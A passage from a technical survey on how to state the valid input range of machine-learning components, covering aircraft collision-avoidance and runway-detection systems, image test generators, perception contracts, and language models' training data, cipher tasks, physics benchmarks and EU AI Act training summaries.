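| Convex hull | 54.7% |
| Affinity, given only samples from outside the region | 4.2% |
| Affinity, also given examples from inside the region | 0.55% |

For the last row, they narrowed the bumps until every known example from the region had an affinity of at most about 0.01. The improvement is large, but anyone who can describe the region can do better with a rule. Rejecting inputs with a vertical separation of up to 300 feet and a remaining time of up to 8 seconds would exclude every point in the region. Examples are more useful when people can recognise bad conditions but can't describe them.

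The method also misses much of the intended range. When Christensen and colleagues used all 622,110 recorded samples and a 10% calibration target, the region included only 59% of the valid test points. For a related system that turns aircraft left or right, it included 46%. These results are compatible with the 10% target because the target concerns new records from the same source, while half of the test points were spread evenly over a slightly enlarged version of the intended range, large parts of which the recorded flights never visited. The region contained almost no invalid points, so its errors were mostly cautious.

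The intended range in the climbing and descending test was a simple box, described exactly by four short limits: relative altitudes of up to 3,000 feet in either direction, climb or descent rates of up to 3,000 feet per minute, times of up to 40 seconds, and nine possible kinds of previous advice. More than 600,000 samples recovered about three fifths of that range. The list of samples is precise enough for a computer to apply, but an engineer can't read it to find out whether a particular manoeuvre is covered.

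Christensen and colleagues also had trouble with a synthetic range in five dimensions and only 1,000 samples. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the method wrongly accepted 86% of test points outside the range. Many small affinities can combine into a large one. For example, 100 samples with an affinity of 0.01 each give a combined value of 0.63. Changing the width of the bumps helped a lot, but the researchers have no principled rule for choosing it in higher dimensions. Calibrating the threshold also helped, excluding between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points in tests on this range and two simpler ones.

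Distances can also be misleading for some quantities. In the turning system, bearings of 179° and −179° are 2 degrees apart, but the method calculates the distance as 358 degrees. The codes for previous advice cause a similar problem, because the method treats advice 1 as closer to advice 2 than to advice 4. A developer has to find and correct such cases by hand, even though the rest of the procedure is automatic.

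Christensen and colleagues warn that their ODD reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It will include unsafe conditions if aircraft often fly in them, and exclude safe conditions that nobody recorded. They therefore offer it as one piece of evidence to use alongside limits written by experts. They also chose not to use a learned detector like the one in the helicopter system, because such a detector would need its own ODD.

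### Conditions computed from the trained model

In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) criticise conformance constraints for ignoring the model. Their tool, DeepInfer, starts from the trained network. It adapts Edsger Dijkstra's idea of the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its result. For example, if a program computes y = 2x + 1 and the result must be at least 7, the weakest precondition is x ≥ 3.

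DeepInfer works in four steps:

1. Require the network's output to be at least 0.95.
2. Work backwards through the network, undoing the calculation in each layer, to get a limit on each input.
3. Count how often each input breaks its limit in a validation set, and take the average of these counts as a threshold.
4. Compare the violations in new data with the threshold, and label each of the model's predictions as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

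Ahmed and colleagues tested 29 small networks trained on four tables of 8 to 28 columns, covering diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit applicants. They report a correlation of 0.88 between violating the conditions and wrong predictions, and 0.98 between satisfying them and correct predictions.

These correlations compare totals for each model, and the tables differ greatly in size. Each bank model made predictions for 2,116 new rows with 28 columns, while each diabetes model had 153 rows with 8 columns. The bank models therefore had far more violations and far more wrong predictions, whether or not the two were related. Among the 12 bank models alone, the published totals give a correlation of about −0.4, so models with more violations tended to have slightly fewer wrong predictions.

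The counts for individual predictions are more informative. Adding them up for each table gives:

| Table | Models | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4 | 184 of 185 (99%) | 426 of 427 (100%) |
| House prices | 4 | 544 of 582 (93%) | 581 of 586 (99%) |
| Bank customers | 12 | 11,047 of 12,556 (88%) | 11,032 of 12,836 (86%) |
| Credit applicants | 9 | 14 of 18 (78%) | 1,390 of 1,782 (78%) |
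| All | 29 | 11,789 of 13,341 (88%) | 13,429 of 15,631 (86%) |

DeepInfer accepted correct predictions slightly more often than wrong ones on house prices, but overall it accepted both about equally often. For one diabetes model, it accepted 33 of 34 wrong predictions. The bank models were right on only about half of the new rows, despite reported accuracies of around 80%, and DeepInfer gave almost no warning of the drop. These counts are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives different numbers of accepted predictions for 18 of the 29 models.

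Ahmed and colleagues emphasise that DeepInfer had a recall of 0.98 on the more accurate models, compared with 0.59 for the earlier tool SelfChecker. Recall here is the share of a model's correct predictions that the tool accepts, so a tool that accepted everything would score 1. DeepInfer accepted every prediction of several models.

The conditions are also not sound, meaning that an input can satisfy them even when the output fails the requirement. Suppose a layer computes x₁ − x₂, and the result must be at least 2. The exact precondition is x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2, which depends on both inputs together. DeepInfer uses a least-squares solution to set a separate limit for each input. The smallest solution of x₁ − x₂ = 2 is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so the limits become x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1. The input (1, 5) satisfies both limits, but the layer's result is −4. The input (3, −2) gives 5, which meets the requirement,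 but it breaks the limit on x₂.

An exact calculation would fix this mistake but leave a more basic problem, which is that a network can give an output of at least 0.95 and still be wrong. The exact weakest precondition would describe only the inputs that produce a high output, and anyone can check that for a particular input by running the network. Unlike the square-root routine, a model that predicts diabetes has no formula for checking its answer. The helicopter engineers could prove by calculation that their network never overflows because the proof didn't require knowing the helicopter's true weight.

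## Can the valid range of an image model be stated in terms people understand?

Developers can state part of an image model's valid range in plain terms by describing the scene and the camera instead of the pixels. Distance, viewing angle, light and weather have names and often units, so people can read and discuss limits on them. But many different images can fit the same description, and a factor it leaves out can still change the model's output. Researchers have tried several ways to narrow this gap, most of which depend on a simulator or a second learned model.

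### From the aircraft's position to the image

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, worked through this approach for a camera system that helps an aircraft land. The learned component draws a box around the runway, and later steps use the box to calculate the aircraft's position. The operational design domain (ODD) starts with limits on six quantities, which Cappi and colleagues call the landing approach cone:

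| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | 2.2° to 3.8° downwards |
| Sideways angle of the approach path | 4° to either side |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | 10° to either side |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | level to 8° down |
| Roll | 10° to either side |

Dario and colleagues used this operational design domain (ODD) in their runway experiment, where the detector worked nearly as well outside the ODD's limits as inside them.

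Even a list this short can contain a contradiction. Cappi and colleagues measure distance to the aiming point, 300 metres beyond the start of the runway, and also require the whole runway to be visible. Taken literally, this definition means that an aircraft 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from the aiming point has already passed the start of the runway, so a forward-facing camera can't see the whole runway.

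The next step is to turn these limits into properties of images. Two matrices do this. The first converts the positions of the runway's corners into coordinates relative to the camera, and the second converts those into pixel positions. For example, suppose a camera points straight ahead, has a 60° field of view and produces images 1,024 pixels wide and high. A point at an angle θ from the camera's axis then appears at a distance from the image centre of

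512 · tan θ / tan 30° ≈ 887 · tan θ pixels

With the wings level, the limits on path and pitch put the aiming point between 3.8° below the axis and 5.8° above it, or between 59 pixels below the image centre and 90 pixels above it. The sideways limits add up to 14°, or 221 pixels. Roll only rotates the image around its centre, so the aiming point always stays within about 240 pixels of it. An image with the aiming point near an edge can't come from an approach inside the cone.

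Geometry says nothing about what a runway looks like, so Cappi and colleagues also sort visual features into four groups:

- **Primary:** features a runway must have, such as its four-sided shape, a clear edge against the ground and its main markings.
- **Secondary:** features that help but may be absent, such as a control tower, taxiways or tyre marks.
- **Tertiary:** features that should make no difference, such as the colour of the vegetation or nearby mountains.
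- **Quaternary:** features of something else, such as the cars and central divider of a highway.

The groups depend on distance. From several kilometres away, the markings may be invisible, leaving little to distinguish a runway from a stretch of highway. A computer also can't apply the lists as tests, because they don't specify how clear an edge must be. Cappi and colleagues suggest comparing the lists with the image features a trained detector relies on. A detector that responds to a tertiary feature has a bias that the developers should remove.

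### Checking a dataset against the description

Cappi and colleagues then checked LARD, a public dataset of mostly synthetic runway images, against four requirements. The images should come from a suitable source, cover the whole ODD (completeness), match the specified distribution of each parameter (representativeness), and have accurate labels.

The labels were the easiest part, because the software that generates the images also calculates where the runway's corners are. To check completeness, Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions, which filled the cone, and mapped the airports, which were spread around the world. To check representativeness, they compared the training set with the test set, which they assumed represented the range faithfully. The shapes and sizes of the runway boxes had similar distributions in both sets. Large boxes were rare, which could be a problem when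 the aircraft is close to the runway.

The similarity is weak evidence, because the same generator produced the training images and most of the test images. The test set included some real footage, in which runways tended to appear slightly lower and further right, apparently because of where the cameras sat in the cockpit. The main question about the source is whether synthetic images resemble real ones closely enough, and Cappi and colleagues left it for future work.

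The operational design domain covered only clear daylight because Google Earth Studio couldn't show bad weather or realistic night scenes. A flight simulator added later made this restriction unnecessary. A pilot could easily mistake "clear daylight only" for a limit of the detector, when it came from the software used to produce the images.

### Same conditions, different images

A single set of factor values corresponds to a vast number of images. If sensor noise can leave each of the 3,145,728 values in a 1,024 by 1,024 colour image unchanged or move it up or down by one step, the number of possible versions of one view has about 1.5 million digits. Most of these differences may be harmless, but some unnamed factors matter.

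Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LARD 2.0* with a new version of the runway dataset. One file specifies the aircraft's position and attitude, the airport, the date and the time, and five programs can draw the scene from it. They trained separate detectors on images from each program. The one trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on new X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four programs, although the approach conditions were the same. Bougacha and colleagues attribute this to X-Plane's runway models and textures, which the ODD doesn't mention. A detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. That is a good reason to use varied sources, but a developer still wouldn't know which other factors missing from the ODD matter.

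The edge of the range is also less exact than its numerical limits imply. The five programs differ by up to a few metres in where they place the same runway, so an aircraft near the limit can be inside the cone in one program and outside it in another. Bougacha and colleagues therefore added a band around the ODD that extends to twice the normal limits. A detector trained to find only runways inside the ODD still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in this band, so a detection does not show that the aircraft is inside the ODD.

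### Generated images that are not valid

Developers can generate images to test parts of a range that their photographs don't cover, but some of these images may not show anything the model should handle. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the model's labels. They used five generators to produce misclassified images based on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet. Two people from a pool of 220 online assessors judged each image.

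Two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, judged the same images. Each uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct the classifier's training images, and rejects an image that it reconstructs badly. They accepted 84% of the generated images on average, but they sometimes disagreed sharply with people. These are some of the widest differences, as percentages of images judged valid:

| Generator and dataset | DAIV | SelfOracle | People |
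|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35 | 35 | 81 |
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 37 | 85 | 100 |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0 | 1 | 61 |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 60 |

The validators rejected readable digits because the background was no longer pure black, and readable house numbers because they were in black and white. They accepted Sinvad's ImageNet pictures because the small details resembled those in the training data, although people saw an incoherent patchwork.

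Riccio and Tonella describe the overall agreement of 78% as good, but a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, averaged the same way, because most of the images were valid. Of the 95 images that both assessors judged invalid, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. All 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus, and SelfOracle rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, whether or not they were valid. These figures leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed, including about a quarter of the house numbers.

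A valid image can still be a bad test if its correct label has changed. The generators rely on slight changes to an image leaving its correct label the same, but only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their original label. Sinvad, for example, turned a 5 into a convincing 1. If the classifier then answers "1", the test counts a correct answer as an error.

Results vary widely between generators. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses language and image models to alter pictures, people correctly classified 99.7% of a sample of 300. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), assessors accepted only 44% of one set of generated digits, but 80% when the researchers kept the generator closer to typical digits, which makes the images more reliable but probably less unusual. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports that validators work significantly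 better when they combine several measures of image quality with labels from people than when they use a single measure.

### Generating images from a written precondition

Another approach starts from the written condition and generates images that meet it. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) includes the requirement that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the component shall not accelerate. The "if" clause is a precondition, but nobody can write "in the same lane" as a formula over pixels. Mozumder and colleagues chose a shorter distance and a milder required response than Virginia's driving law implies, so that any violation of the requirement also violates the law.

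Their method has four steps:

1. Label the training images with terms from a glossary, such as "within 10 metres".
2. Select the images that meet the precondition.
3. Adapt an image generator to these images and use it to produce new ones.
4. Run the component on the new images and check its output against the requirement.

They tested 19 requirements on handwritten digits, faces and images from a driving simulator. To check the generated images, they trained a classifier for each glossary term. According to these classifiers, 91.9% of the images met their precondition.

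The classifiers were right 94.5% of the time on average, but the one for wavy hair was right only 70.8% of the time, partly because people had mislabelled images in the face dataset. For the precondition "wearing eyeglasses and has wavy hair", the classifiers accepted only 54.6% of real images with those labels, but at least 84% of generated images. Mozumder and colleagues think the generator learned the right features despite the bad labels. It may also have produced unusually clear examples, which would make it a poor source of difficult tests.

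In the driving tests, an image that didn't meet the precondition could cause correct behaviour to be counted as a failure. One requirement was to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres in front. About 11% of the tests failed. People examined 30 of these failures, and every image showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the component was right not to accelerate. Mozumder and colleagues then removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data. With the new generator, one test in 1,000 failed, and its image didn't meet the precondition either.

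The reported false-positive rates are below 11.5% for all requirements, but they are shares of all tests. All the green-light failures in that sample were false alarms.

Other failures exposed a gap in the written condition. The component often didn't slow down for a red light, and in the generated images that people examined, the light was far down the road. A developer could respond by adding "within 25 metres" to the requirement.

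### Environments in which the whole system is safe

A perception contract describes how wrong a vision component may be before the system around it becomes unsafe. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, tested the idea on a simulated aircraft that estimates its position and angles from camera images as it lands. For each true state x of the aircraft, the contract gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has two conditions:

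- **Conformance:** in every environment covered, the component's estimate for state x is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if every estimate is in M(x), the aircraft stays within a safe region all the way to the runway.

Correctness can be proved without looking at images, because it depends only on the controls and the physics of flight. Conformance depends on a neural network, and Li and colleagues could only test it on samples.

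Each environment is described by the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. The algorithm fits a set, M, to sampled estimates and calculates everywhere the aircraft could go if its estimates stay in M. If the aircraft could leave the safe region, the algorithm removes environments where the estimates are poor, divides the starting positions into smaller groups and tries again.

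Li and colleagues wanted at least 90% conformance, with a margin of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.001. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes ln(1,000)/(2 · 0.01²), or about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds, 92.4% of the estimates conformed. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining environments were safe, while 8 of 10 in the removed environments were unsafe.

The resulting range is in terms a pilot would recognise, and separate limits on each factor would not describe it accurately. At certain sun angles, the system worked in fairly dim light but failed in nearly normal light, because glare hid the runway markings.

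However, the safety proof holds only if every estimate conforms. In the 30 safe landings, about 1.4% of estimates did not, or around 14 per landing, and one aircraft left the region that the calculation had predicted. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover these flights. Without it, the evidence is 30 safe landings out of 30, which is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10%.

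The simulator varied only two factors in this analysis, and Li and colleagues warn that the guarantees assume that deployment has the same sampling distribution. The later *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also checks conformance only against recorded inputs and outputs, because the vision system and its dependence on the environment are so complex.

### Attaching probabilities to the scene

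A list of conditions specifies what can occur but not how often, and a test score depends on both. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7%.

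Wiesbrock's proposal starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can appear in a scene, their properties and how they relate to each other. The ontology divides all possible scenes into classes, such as "black dog with a long snout". A developer then gives each class a probability, which sets how much the model's accuracy on that class counts towards its overall accuracy.

The developer states how common each value is on its own and describes the main dependencies, such as high-speed railway lines having gentler curves. An algorithm then works out the probability of each combination, because there are too many to fill in by hand. Wiesbrock built a simple model of a railway this way, with tracks, signals, road crossings and weather. Developers can draw test scenes from such a model, or use its probabilities to reweight existing test results.

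The ontology should be detailed enough that the model's failure rate is the same throughout each class. Wiesbrock calls this the uniformity hypothesis, and it means that factors the ontology leaves out don't affect the failure rate. The X-Plane detector would violate it if the classes listed only the approach conditions, because its accuracy also depended on which program drew the image. Wiesbrock concedes that developers can hardly achieve this level of detail systematically, but argues that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none. However, a bad estimate of the proportions can be worse than none, since assuming equal numbers of cats and dogs would give 90%, much closer to the truth than either tester's result.

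The experimental support so far is limited. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) tested a classifier of pedestrians' attributes with a reported accuracy of about 95.5%. Test images spread evenly over the possible combinations of attributes gave a clearly different accuracy. Matching the frequency of each attribute brought the result closer to 95.5%, and modelling the dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. But they drew all the test images from the training data, so the experiment shows that proportions affect the score, not that the method predicts accuracy on new images. Wiesbrock's 2026 report names a thorough trial on a concrete AI system as the next step.

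Even with a probability model, an overall miss rate can also hide a higher rate for one group. Wiesbrock describes a detector that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It could meet that target overall while missing people with dark skin twice as often as the target allows, if it almost never missed people with light skin. The ontology allows a separate requirement for each group, provided someone has listed skin colour as a factor.

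### When another model decides what is in range

Several of these methods use one learned model to decide whether an image is suitable for testing another. Mozumder and colleagues used learned models to label some of the training images, generate the new images and check them. Small errors in these models add up. If a precondition has three terms, and each term's classifier is right 94.5% of the time with independent errors, all three will be right for only about 84% of images.

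The checking model also has a valid range, which is just as hard to describe in pixels. It may share the blind spots of the model under test if both learned from the same data, as in DAIV and SelfOracle. If the training set contains no photographs taken through a wet lens, a validator might reject readable ones as unfamiliar, and developers would then remove tests they needed.

People can review the checker's results, but they don't always agree, as happened with the house numbers. Some conditions are also hard to judge by eye. Mozumder and colleagues point out that a person can hardly tell from a picture whether a vehicle is 9.5 or 10.5 metres away.

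Factors that can be measured without the image do not require a second model. Navigation equipment can give the aircraft's position, which together with the time determines the sun's angle, and a laser sensor can measure the distance to the car in front. A range defined by such factors is easier to enforce, though the instruments can also fail.

Worn runway markings and a dirty lens may be visible only in the image, so a learned checker may be unavoidable. Its developers should then test it on images that people have judged, and report separately how many good images it rejects and how many bad ones it accepts, instead of a single agreement rate.

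## What range can be stated for a language model trained on web text?

Developers can state a range for a language model by reporting how well a particular version did on a named task. They can't get a usable range from the training text, which is too large to read and usually secret. A model may also fail on a problem that resembles its training text and solve one that no document answers. Stating a range by task also has a weakness, because a model can do well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same.

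### Why the training text is hard to use

A few developers publish all their training data. One model with public data is OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 26,000 years to read it all. The model learned from this text in three stages:

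| Stage | What the model learns from | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Predicting the next token, mostly in web text | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | More prediction, on a smaller collection | 34 billion |
| Post-training | Example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards for correct answers | 1.6 billion |

Post-training uses less than 0.04% of the tokens, but it turns a program that continues text into one that follows instructions. Part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Those answers are not in any collected corpus, so even a complete list of documents leaves out some of what shaped the model. The model has no single training distribution that its inputs could belong to.

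The input format doesn't narrow the range, because any string of text is a legal input. Geometry doesn't help much either, because there is evidence that token embeddings don't lie on a smooth surface. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that it is hard to construct a dataset that is out of distribution for a model trained on so much text. Its experiments therefore start with a small model trained only on simple stories without typing errors, so a misspelled word is certain to be new to it.

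### Four meanings of "in distribution"

Suppose a user asks a model to decode a sentence in which someone has moved every letter 12 places along the alphabet. Whether this request is in distribution depends on what has to match the training data:

- **Exact text:** The encoded sentence is almost certainly not in the corpus.
- **Topic:** Web text includes plenty of writing about ciphers.
- **Task:** Examples with a shift of 12 are rare. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common, according to McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*.
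- **Steps:** Counting back 12 letters takes the same skill as counting back 13.

Defining the range by exact text is too strict, because people mostly use language models for requests that nobody has written before. Defining it by topic is too loose. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models with 3.36 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens from a different web corpus. All three corpora contained at least 99.98% of the words in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but the models scored 73.65%, 70.20% and 60.77%. Defining the range by tasks or steps is more promising, and most of the evidence concerns these two options.

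### Common tasks and probable answers

McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict text would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, even if both were equally simple. They tested this on GPT-4, using the 25 possible shift ciphers. The scores are now history, but the pattern was striking:

| Shift | Sentences decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | at least 50% |
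| Each of the other 22 | under 3% |

GPT-4 could decode shift ciphers with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are also the three most common shifts in C4, a public collection of web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13. This range can't be stated as a limit on the size of the shift, because GPT-4 managed 1 and 3 but scored only 2% on 2. Its wrong answers were also fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

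Frequency did not fully predict performance. GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from C4, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

Accuracy depended on the answer as well as the task. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13% when it was a jumble of words. A precondition could not include this, because the caller doesn't know the answer yet.

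A year later, the same researchers tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). It was much better at rare tasks, correctly forming acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on ordinary ones, so a rare task can still take more tokens even when accuracy no longer differs.

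Rare tasks might differ from common ones in other ways, so these comparisons don't prove that frequency is the cause. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that changed the frequencies directly. Small models were trained from scratch on web text mixed with practice sentences, some of which stated which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country mentioned more often in the training text. Later they favoured whichever country came first, or last, in the question. They learned to compare areas only if there were enough practice sentences.

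When Chan and colleagues chose web text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference for familiar names became much weaker. This is good evidence of a causal effect, although the chosen text also differed in subject matter. In models trained on ordinary text, the preference faded but never disappeared.

The paper also examined four OLMo-2 models trained on the same public web corpus. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area, while those with 13 billion and 32 billion did. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the corpus alone whether a model trained on it can make these comparisons.

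### Familiar steps in a new order

If steps are what matter, a model should be able to combine steps it already knows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models trained from scratch, so the exact contents of the training data were known. The models learned to write out intermediate steps while applying two operations to short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

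In one test, the training data covered three of the four ways to apply two operations in a row. The missing one was moving the first letter to the end twice, which turns APPLE into PLEAP. The models were right every time on combinations from the training data but 0.01% of the time on the missing one, even though they had been trained on the operation itself.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that such reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their own follow-up suggests a milder reading, because the model quickly learned the task when they trained it further on data in which the missing combination made up about 0.015%. Training on three combinations of two operations also puts little pressure on a model to learn a general rule for combining things, whereas web text contains an enormous variety of combinations. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after training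 two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the same artificial tasks, but acknowledge that letter strings may not capture the complexity of real language.

They also offer a formula that relates errors to the distance from the training data. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ

where B is the largest possible loss on one input. Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the right-hand side is at least B, so the formula allows any error at all. If a program can tell training text from users' requests with 75% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%, Δ is already at least 0.5. Web pages and requests to a chatbot are surely easier to tell apart than that. The formula therefore sets no useful limit for a deployed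 model.

### Calculations that no document contains

Results from 2026 show how far models can go beyond the text they learned from. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models with tools for tasks such as running programs, on 50 unpublished calculations collected from experts in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web search and 46 without it. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

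Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* that the strongest models scored above 95% on 75 problems in quantum field theory.

These results show that a model can do more than reproduce exact text, because the answers were not available to copy, although most of the methods were. Chandra and colleagues call the calculations "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result. Contributors often took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it. Since the agents did nearly as well without web search, Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature.

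One problem that requires adapting a known method asks for a quantity from the theory of black holes in four dimensions, and a published paper works out a similar case in five. A solver has to find or remember the paper, change its equations, and solve the new ones numerically. GPT-6 Astra did this correctly. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. The problem was equally close to the published paper for all three models, so a user could not have judged from that closeness which model to trust.

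Some successes are harder to describe as adaptations. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. No document contained a solution, and mathematicians who knew the literature had not found one.

These proofs may combine familiar steps, as most human proofs do, but that doesn't help to define a range. The letter-string models knew both operations and failed to combine them, while GPT-6 Astra combined and adapted much more complicated ones. A rule that accepts every problem made of familiar steps would therefore be wrong for the weaker models. If people decide that the steps were familiar only after seeing a correct answer, they can't use the rule to predict which problems a model will solve.

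A better test would deliberately vary the distance from published work. *PHYRD* (2026) partly does this by separating the derivation of published results from analysis under changed conditions. The remaining failures there involve missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra.

The physics score also supports a narrower claim than it seems to. The 50 problems were not a random sample, because the organisers invited experts they knew and needed problems with easily checked answers. Even if the problems had been a random sample of some class, one failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 9% in that class. The one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed with web search asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. Chandra and colleagues expect that people could construct more like it.

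### Searching the training text

With a public corpus, developers can at least search for text that may have shaped an answer. OLMoTrace does this for OLMo models. It uses an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each one, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

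In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. In one step, it calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace found that line word for word in the post-training data. The match covers only that step, and the same calculation occurs in many problems. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer and isn't evidence that the answer is right.

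Exact matching also misses near-copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code leaves only short, common fragments to match, so the true source no longer comes first in the results. The matches that are found may not be in the part of the output that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's answers on moral questions and found little copied text. Of that text, 86% was in the intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision.

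Tracing can't check a precondition, because it starts from an answer and a precondition has to be checked before there is one. A user could search the training data for the request instead, but would rarely find a long match, even for requests the model handles easily. Search tools are more useful for research, such as counting how often each country appears in a corpus. They also require public data. More of this data is becoming available, including *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), 8 terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, but the developers of the strongest models don't publish their training data.

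### What the EU summaries contain

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, name the main public datasets, and describe the other sources. Large companies that collected text from websites themselves must also list the top 10% of those websites' domain names by amount of content.

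The template asks for much less about quantities. For text, a company ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The company doesn't have to give the exact mix of sources. OpenAI ticked the largest range in its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, as it had for GPT-5.2, released nine months earlier, and for GPT-5.5 in between.

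Some companies provide even less than the template requires. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades the summaries, found 80 of them and believed that 46 other models should have one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. AIAL gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) reported that no company had listed the websites it collected data from. Most said they used Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of much of the web, but not which version.

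Even a complete summary would not state a model's valid range. The summaries mainly exist to help people such as copyright holders find out whether a company used their work, and the AI Act covers input specifications separately, in its rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse the data are, but they can't determine from a list of sources whether a particular request is covered. Data accurately described as "web forums" could contain many examples of one cipher and almost none of another. The four OLMo-2 models could also have nearly identical summaries, though only two of them learned to compare countries by area.

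Two entries in the template resemble limits on inputs. One is the date of the latest data, since users should not ask about later events unless the model can search for them. The other is the list of languages, though the data may include too little of a listed language to be useful.

### Ranges stated by task

The alternative is to name a task, collect typical inputs, and measure performance. A developer might state that a model extracts the total from English and German invoices, with 98% accuracy on 2,000 invoices from the intended customers. This statement doesn't need to describe the training text. The usual statistics apply as long as future invoices come from the same source as the tested ones.

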